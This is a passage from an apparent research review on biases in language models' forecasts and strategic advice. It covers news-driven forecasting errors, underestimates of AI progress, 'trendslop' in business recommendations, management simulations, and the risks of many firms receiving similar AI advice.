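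These models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the questions covered all kinds of news. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) tested larger models and scored technology separately. It asked four models 25 questions about computing, consumer electronics, emerging technologies and the technology industry, first without news and then with up to ten article excerpts.

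| Model | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 68% |

In finance, by contrast, news made all four models more accurate. Each question is worth four percentage points, so the largest drop in accuracy on technology is four questions, and another sample might give quite different results. The figures also don't show whether the new errors were mostly too optimistic or too pessimistic.

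Karkar and Chopra give examples, from outside technology, of news misleading a model. In one, a model first predicted with 85% confidence that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. When given headlines calling such a rise "likely", it wrongly switched to yes, treating a rumour as a decision. In another, a model correctly predicted that a share index would not pass 6,050 on a particular day, but reversed its forecast when given news of "record highs" and analysts' higher targets, because it gave too much weight to the last few days.

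A company's announcement of a coming product could mislead a model in the same way. The announcement shows that the company intends to launch, but a model may treat it as evidence that the launch will be on time. Models may also extend recent trends too far, even without the influence of news coverage. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), smaller models forecast artificial series of numbers and, like people, predicted that recent highs and lows would last longer than they did.

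The Brier scores in Karkar and Chopra's study are less trustworthy than the accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly when given no news, but its Brier score was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. This is probably because the model sometimes gave its confidence in the answer "no" and the scoring treated that number as the probability of "yes".

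### Forecasts of AI progress

Promotional writing about AI may make a model's forecasts about AI too optimistic. But a model's training text ends months before anyone uses the model, so in a fast-moving field it may also underestimate what AI can already do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath. Claude Fable 5, whose training text ends in January 2026, would have learned about much lower scores and, without a search, might forecast that 98% was still far off.

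The largest relevant test is by Wu and colleagues, who collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI, and asked models to predict the month each one would become public. On advances after their training cutoffs, all six models gave dates that were too late. The median error ranged from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, with GPT-5.4 at 6.5 months.

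This apparent opposite of hype may arise because the test included only advances that had already happened. Suppose a model forecasts that two projects will take two years each, but one takes one year and the other takes three. The forecasts are right on average. But if researchers collect their cases after two years, they find only the faster project, and the model seems to predict progress a year too late. As with the hype cycle, a fair test would follow every project from the start, including those that never succeed.

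The models' dates for AI were more accurate than those for biology, chemistry, physics or medicine. On a scale where 1 means the exact month, they averaged 0.48 for AI and between 0.20 and 0.29 for the other four. The score measures only the size of the error, so it doesn't show whether the AI dates were also late.

Wu and colleagues asked six models a few questions before anyone knew the answers. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI can operate a computer, was 79.6%. They gave the models this figure and asked when the record would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.4% in May, sooner than any of the models had predicted. Because the models started from the correct record, they must have underestimated the speed of progress. But this is only one question, and the six models' errors are not independent.

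The same models forecast scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The record in April was 56.8% without tools such as web search, and the models predicted between 59% and 68% by October 2026. That date has now passed, so comparing the forecasts with the October record would take little work and would show whether the models overestimated or underestimated AI progress, and by how much.

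Forecasts can be too low even when outdated training text isn't the cause. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many models on a common scale of ability and extrapolated the trend. An extrapolation made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress, which sped up when reasoning models arrived. Human forecasters mostly underestimated progress too, as Todd's scoring showed, although Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a test on which they overestimated it.

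People can outperform an older model when both have the same information. Wu and colleagues gave human participants and GPT-4o identical evidence about 100 AI advances. On yes-or-no questions, the people were right 73% of the time and GPT-4o 52.5%. However, the participants answered after many of the events had happened. They were told to skip any they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised.

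The evidence on test scores and research results slightly favours the view that models underestimate how fast AI will progress, but it is too limited to show how much of this comes from the training cutoff. Researchers could test this by asking one model the same questions with and without a list of current results. If the list removed most of the underestimate, outdated knowledge would be the main cause.

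None of this applies to predictions about business, where managers have tended to expect too much change from AI. Nobody seems to have scored model forecasts of revenue, layoffs or adoption separately.

### People who forecast with a model's help

A slanted forecast does more harm if its reader believes it. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) gave some people an assistant that followed the principles of superforecasting and gave others a deliberately bad one. The bad assistant was instructed to ignore base rates, comparable cases and outside predictions, and to present extreme views as objective.

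The study found that assistants made people's forecasts more accurate. On one question, the group with the bad assistant did better than both other groups, mostly because fewer of its members gave answers at the limit where the researchers had trimmed extreme values. This is only weak evidence that bad advice is harmless, since talking to any assistant may discourage wild guesses.

The bad assistant was also extreme rather than optimistic, so its errors could go in either direction. A test of hype would need an assistant that consistently overrates new technologies and a measure of whether its users' forecasts became too high.

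Schoenegger and colleagues showed two models the median forecast of a human crowd and let them revise their own forecasts. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's original forecast with the crowd's did slightly better, at 0.13 and 0.14. Averaging works well when two forecasters make different mistakes, but if people and models have both absorbed the same inflated coverage, their average will still be too high.

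### Correcting the slant

Lu and Zhang tested several changes to their most basic system, which had scored 0.250 with news:

| Change | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Emphasise base rates, distrust speculative coverage, and keep only the five most relevant articles | 0.184 |
| Make a separate forecast from each article, plus one from no article, and take the median | 0.222 |
| Use only the 2,000 most common publishers | 0.248 |
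| Use no news | 0.159 |

The first change, which combined new instructions with stricter selection, lowered the average forecast from 49% to 39%. That drop accounts for most of the change's benefit, but the separate effects of the instructions and the selection are unknown. Separate forecasts help because no single estimate can use the number of articles as evidence. Restricting the publishers had little effect, perhaps because well-known outlets also report plans and rumours.

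This small model did best without news, but that can't be general advice because the leading systems all depend on current information. Even without news, the model did worse than a constant forecast of the 15% base rate, which would have scored 0.127. Market prices scored 0.074.

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. When Cho and Koshiyama stated one in the question, such as a 25% acceptance rate, the models repeated it and the slant disappeared. Warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic removed only about a third of its slant. Stating a base rate therefore worked better than a warning, but someone has to find the right one. Regulators keep records of how many drugs win approval after early trials, while the first commercial use of a new kind of quantum computer may have no good comparison.

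Prompts can also encourage general caution. The standard prompt for bots run by Metaculus includes the reminder that "the world changes slowly most of the time" and that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This advice is sensible for questions about product launches and new laws, but it could make a model worse at predicting AI test scores, where the usual error has been to expect too little change.

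Recalibration has the same problem. Subtracting the average error of 34 points from each of Lu and Zhang's forecasts would have improved the score from 0.250 to about 0.134. This overstates the benefit because the correction is calculated from the answers, while a real system would have to learn it from earlier questions. If most of those questions concerned politics and business, the system would learn to lower every probability, including those for advances in AI that the model already forecast to arrive later than they did. A developer would need separate corrections for different subjects, and there may be few resolved questions about technology to learn from.

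Developers can also train a model directly on recorded outcomes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models to judge which of two ideas in language-technology research would produce better test results, and they matched or outperformed much larger models. Comparing two ideas avoids any bias towards answering yes, because the model must pick one. But it doesn't correct overall optimism, since a model can rank every idea correctly and still expect all of them to work better than they will.

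## How does the slant affect strategic advice?

Managers also ask models for strategic advice, such as whether to compete on price, automate a department or invest in an unproven technology. This advice is harder to check than a forecast, because a company rarely finds out how the option it rejected would have turned out. Researchers can instead test whether models give the same advice to very different companies.

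### Seven either-or choices

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, coined the word "trendslop" for models' preference for fashionable strategies whatever the context. They asked seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to pick one option from each of these pairs:

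- explore new markets, or get more out of the existing business
- centralise authority, or decentralise it
- aim for short-term results, or long-term ones
- compete with rivals, or collaborate with them
- innovate radically, or step by step
- differentiate (sell something distinctive at a higher price), or lead on cost (sell a standard product more cheaply)
- automate jobs, or augment them (give the people who do them better tools)

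Each model answered 50 times. Nearly all the models favoured the same option in most pairs, with especially strong support for differentiation, augmentation and long-term results. Levina says the models chose the same options "almost uniformly" across thousands of simulations. They clearly split only on the choice between new markets and the existing business, where ChatGPT strongly favoured new markets.

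Romasanta and colleagues then ran two larger experiments on ChatGPT alone, each with more than 15,000 trials. In one, they varied the prompt by reversing the order of the options, telling the model that it was the manager, asking for pros and cons, or promising a reward for success. They report that, for differentiation and augmentation, no prompt change lowered the share of popular answers by even 2%. On the other five pairs, answers typically moved by 22%, either towards or away from the popular option. Most of that shift came from reversing the order of the options, which cut the share of popular answers by 19%.

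The other experiment varied the company, from a bank or a hospital to a start-up or a nonprofit, and described it in anything from a few words to a detailed scenario. This changed the answers by 11% on average, again in both directions. ChatGPT adjusted its answers somewhat to suit the company but mostly kept its general preferences.

### Fashion, forced choices and option order

Favouring a fashionable management idea is different from exaggerating what a technology can do. Few of the seven pairs involve technology, and in those the popular answers are the modest ones. The models tended to advise companies to keep their workers and give them better tools, whereas a model that had absorbed inflated claims about AI would presumably advise replacing workers with it. They also favoured step-by-step innovation over radical innovation. The study is good evidence that the models share a slant in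 business advice, but if anything it counts slightly against the idea that they inherit technology hype.

The study by Romasanta and colleagues also doesn't show where the slant comes from. They attribute it to the training text, in which start-up advice about finding a "unique value proposition" is far more common than stories about efficient supply chains. But they tested only finished assistants, so post-training could be responsible. The slant may also reflect a preference for certain cultural values rather than for what is fashionable. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose between pieces of advice written in the styles of different cultures. Every model chose the Nordic style, which is egalitarian and consensus-based, most often, and on average about twice as often as chance would predict. A preference for such values would also explain why models recommend collaboration, decentralisation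 and augmentation.

The either-or format may make the models look more one-sided than they are. Suppose a careful adviser believes that differentiation suits 60% of companies. If the adviser knows nothing about a particular company, they should recommend differentiation every time, not just 60% of the time. The article treats an even split as neutral, but an adviser who produced one would be choosing at random.

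This objection is weaker for the trials that described a company, if the descriptions gave a reason to prefer one option. A better test would use pairs of companies whose circumstances clearly call for opposite strategies and count how often the model changes its advice.

When ChatGPT did not have to choose between two options, it often recommended both. Romasanta and colleagues call this the "hybrid trap", because low costs and a distinctive product require different strengths, and a company that pursues both may achieve neither. The warning is fair for differentiation and cost, but less convincing for short-term and long-term results, since almost every company has to care about both.

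Large order effects suggest that ChatGPT has only weak preferences on five of the seven pairs, but even weak preferences can mislead a user. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models can turn small, accidental asymmetries into stable preferences, and warns that the order of options in a prompt could influence people who rely on the advice. A manager can guard against this by asking again with the order reversed and treating contradictory answers as no preference. But ChatGPT kept preferring differentiation and augmentation under every change of prompt, so its preference for those two looks strong.

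The study does not show that the popular advice is bad. The article points out that Walmart and Costco built their businesses on low costs, and that Michael Porter, whose work is a foundation of strategy theory, regarded cost leadership as a sound position. But two famous successes don't show how often cost leadership works, and the researchers did not compare the models' advice with business results or with what human experts would have said. The study does show that ChatGPT gives nearly every company the same answer on at least two important questions, and that its other answers depend less on the company than a manager might assume.

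### A simulated choice between old and new technology

Business simulations can measure the results of a model's strategic decisions. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) put 34 models in charge of a simulated battery company for up to eight years. The company started with about 80% of its revenue from an established technology and 20% from an emerging one. Each year the model received sales figures, customer preferences and market news, then set prices, sales forecasts and research budgets. The overall score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the emerging technology.

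Several models from early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the average of 249 MBA students. The newer GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did better on most other tests, scored below the students. They earned good profits but neglected the emerging technology. GPT-5 paused all research on it in some years, giving reasons such as "long lead times".

The researchers changed the names in the simulation, a well-known teaching exercise, so that the models would not recognise it. They called the emerging technology a "Quantum Storage Cell". The newer models spent little on it, even though its name included a fashionable word.

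This is the most direct evidence here on how models treat an unproven technology, and it shows that they have too little enthusiasm for it. The pattern held in an easier version of the simulation, where the company could not fire the model for poor results. When Allen and McDonald told the models to focus on the emerging technology, the newer ones improved slightly. Earlier models such as o3-mini, which had done best without that instruction, overspent on the technology and were fired much sooner. A manager who is enthusiastic about a technology could therefore get an over-enthusiastic plan from a model that would otherwise have given a balanced one.

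The results depend partly on the scoring, because two of its three parts reward revenue. An owner who cared only about profit would rate GPT-5 much higher. The students were also taking a course that covered disruptive innovation, which probably led them to expect the new technology to matter. The study covers only one simulated company, and developers have since replaced the models that ran it.

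The simulation also casts doubt on whether a model's either-or choices predict how it would spend money. ChatGPT strongly favoured new markets when picking a slogan, but GPT-5 protected the existing business when managing a budget. Models' stated trust in algorithms was also a poor guide to how they bet.

### Do models give the average of what people have written?

McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, offers a general explanation for why models give conventional advice. Training favours patterns that are common in the text, and the procedure that picks each word usually ignores the least likely candidates. McBride concludes that models express the "center of gravity" of what people have written on a subject. McBride uses "mean" loosely to refer to this center, not to an arithmetic average.

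On this account, a model would repeat hype only where hype dominates the relevant text. Users can ask for an unpopular view, but McBride replies that they would first have to know which popular belief is wrong.

*Mean Articulation Machines* sorts strategic tasks by how far they depend on familiar patterns in text:

| Difficulty for models | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Easy | Finding and combining documented information, summarising majority views, applying standard strategy frameworks |
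| Moderate | Drawing analogies, recombining familiar ideas, routine calculations |
| Hard | Explaining puzzling evidence, strict deduction, reasoning about causes, inventing strategies that break with industry practice |
| Hardest | Deciding when nobody knows the odds, long-range planning, finding true ideas that contradict many accepted beliefs |

The first iPhone is McBride's main example of the hardest kind. In 2006 the industry believed a good phone needed physical keys or a stylus, a removable battery, a plastic screen, a stripped-down operating system and, for a premium model, a fast 3G connection. Apple rejected all five. McBride argues that a model trained on the text of 2006 would have suggested a slightly better BlackBerry.

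That is plausible, but it is a thought experiment that starts from a success, as does a hype cycle fitted only to technologies that survived. An adviser who always recommended going against an industry's beliefs would have been right about the iPhone but might still have ruined most clients.

McBride also claims that models with the current architecture "will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs". This is already wrong for science. AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, as Todd reported. McBride's argument relies mostly on next-word prediction, but later training can reward a model for a correct answer even if that answer was rare or absent in its training text.

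Strategy may be different because it can't be checked the way a proof can. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), an essay by the editors of the journal issue in which McBride's paper appeared, argues that companies' adoption of AI for strategy will depend on verification and governance as well as ability. Developers may find it harder to train models away from popular strategies if they have no reliable way to reward good ones. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) partly supports McBride. It summarises recent tests as showing that leading models write coherent strategies but struggle to adapt, respond to competitors and find a distinctive position.

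*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. The study tested models on 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training cutoffs. The models compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, and predicted which project would raise more. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79% of the pairs correctly. The best human forecaster, from a group that included 346 managers and three investors with MBA training, ordered about 60% correctly.

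So models can make useful judgements about new ventures before anyone knows the outcome, which McBride places among the harder tasks. But the outcome they predicted was money raised, which measures how much a project appealed to backers. A model that had learned what excites people could predict this very well without knowing whether the product would work or ever be delivered, so the result doesn't show that models can see past hype. A model could also rank ventures well while being too optimistic about all of them.

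### When many organisations get the same advice

A slant that does little harm to one company can matter more when hundreds of companies get advice with the same slant. Suppose 100 companies each ask whether to adopt a technology that would lose them money, and each has a 30% chance of being told to adopt it. If they follow the advice, 30 of them will make the mistake on average. The chance that many more make it at once depends on how often the companies get the same answer.

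Let s be the chance that all 100 companies receive one shared answer. Otherwise, each gets an independent one. The number of companies that make the mistake then has

standard deviation = √[100 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (1 + 99s)]

| Chance of a shared answer (s) | Average number of mistakes | Standard deviation | Chance that more than half make the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 4.6 | less than 0.01% |
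| 0.2 | 30 | 20.9 | 6% |
| 1 | 30 | 45.8 | 30% |

The average never changes, so a study that measured only average accuracy would miss the difference, though a bank that had lent to all 100 companies would notice it. A slant towards technology would make things worse by raising the 30%. If it rose to 60%, about 60 companies would adopt the technology even if their advisers were otherwise independent.

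Shared errors also limit the value of a second opinion. If k models make errors of the same typical size, and any two models' errors have a correlation of r, then averaging their estimates leaves this share of the original error variance:

r + (1 − r) ÷ k

Averaging ten models leaves 28% of a single model's error variance if the correlation between their errors is 0.2, but 82% if it is 0.8. Averaging also does not reduce a bias that all the models share. Allen and McDonald suggest consulting several models because any one of them may have unknown weaknesses, but Csaszar and colleagues found that combining models did not beat the best single model in the Kickstarter test.

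How alike are the answers in practice? Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models, most of them open, on 279 open-ended questions. They calculated

similarity = (distance between random answers − distance between models) ÷ (distance between random answers − distance within a model)

The models' answers are similar in meaning but worded differently, so a manager who consults two models may think the opinions are more independent than they are. The models scored 0.91 for similarity in overall meaning and 0.81 for the content of individual sentences, but only 0.34 on one measure of shared wording. A score of 1 means that two models' answers to a question differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they differ as much as randomly chosen answers.

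However, the 0.91 probably overstates the agreement, because the measure behind it mainly detects shared topics and might rate "adopt AI now" and "don't adopt AI yet" as quite similar. People's ratings of how close two answers were in meaning had a correlation of 0.42 with this measure and 0.61 with the sentence-level one. Between 2024 and 2026, newer models repeated themselves more but grew less like one another on 14 of the 21 measures that changed clearly, although the overall meaning of their answers converged.

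None of this measures whether models make the same mistakes in strategic advice. Evidence from the strategy studies is mixed. Seven models agreed closely on differentiation, but o3-mini and GPT-5, released by the same company within a year, ran the battery business very differently. The right value of s for real companies could be well above zero but far below 1.

Companies could also make similar decisions because their models react to recent events in the same way. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) had models decide how much stock to order. The models chased recent demand significantly more than people do. If many retailers relied on them, a brief craze for a new gadget could leave all of them with too much stock.

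Similar advice can cause problems even when it is sound. If every company in a market differentiates in the same direction, none stands out. Companies might also profit from the similarity at their customers' expense. Neshenko and Ryall, whose paper is summarized in the *Strategy Science March 2026 Special Issue* (2026), show that AI-driven strategies can settle into tacit collusion, where rivals stop competing hard without agreeing to. Such companies have a reason to stop innovating, which is nearly the opposite of rushing into new technology.

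### Does the advice change decisions?

Slanted advice can do harm only if someone heeds it. In an experiment by Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, also summarised in the *Strategy Science March 2026 Special Issue*, managers used AI to evaluate strategic options under time pressure. They considered more factors, but felt more overloaded and less ownership of the decision, and their foresight did not improve. AI evidently changed how they thought, but the experiment doesn't show that it pushed them towards any particular option.

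Csaszar and colleagues describe an experiment by Camuffo and others in which the type of assistant determined whether people examined its advice critically or handed the decision over to it. A slanted model would probably do more damage if its design led people to hand over decisions.

These studies don't follow any company that adopted AI, or another new technology, because a model recommended it. Trabelsi and colleagues found that models often put AI first in lists of careers and start-up ideas, but that doesn't show that a company would act on such a list. Several steps lie between promotional text and a bad investment, and researchers have tested them separately, in different settings.

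The evidence is thinner still for governments, because the participants in these experiments were managers, investors and students. Some agencies do horizon scanning, which means looking for early signs of important changes, including new technologies. If McBride is right about rare ideas, a model would be worst at this task, because few people have written about a change when its first signs appear. It might instead return a polished list of technologies that are already famous. Several governments using similar models could then overlook the same development. This worry is reasonable, but it extends findings about companies to a different kind of work.

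Human advisers follow fashions too. In *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, Rogelberg (2026) cites the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, who argue that consultants often create only an "impression of value". Romasanta and colleagues compare the models to a junior consultant who repeats what is popular. However, they did not give their seven choices to any consultants, so we don't know whether people would have been less predictable.

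Agreement between models and experts can't show which judges strategies better. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Csaszar and colleagues found that models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. The models' ratings of start-up pitches had a correlation of 0.52 with those of venture capitalists. Csaszar and colleagues point out that the models and experts could share the same biases.

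Like a large consultancy, a model can spread one idea among many clients, but it can reach far more of them at a much lower price, so a slant of the same size could affect more decisions. But a manager can question a model as often as necessary and ask it to argue the other side. Romasanta and colleagues recommend this, for example by asking for the strongest case for cost leadership. They also suggest asking for real companies that succeeded or failed with each option, and using models to widen the range of options while people make the choice.

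These habits should help a manager notice neglected options, but they don't show how much to discount the option the model recommends. Recalibration can estimate that discount for forecasts, but it needs many past results, and a company makes only a few major strategic decisions in a decade.
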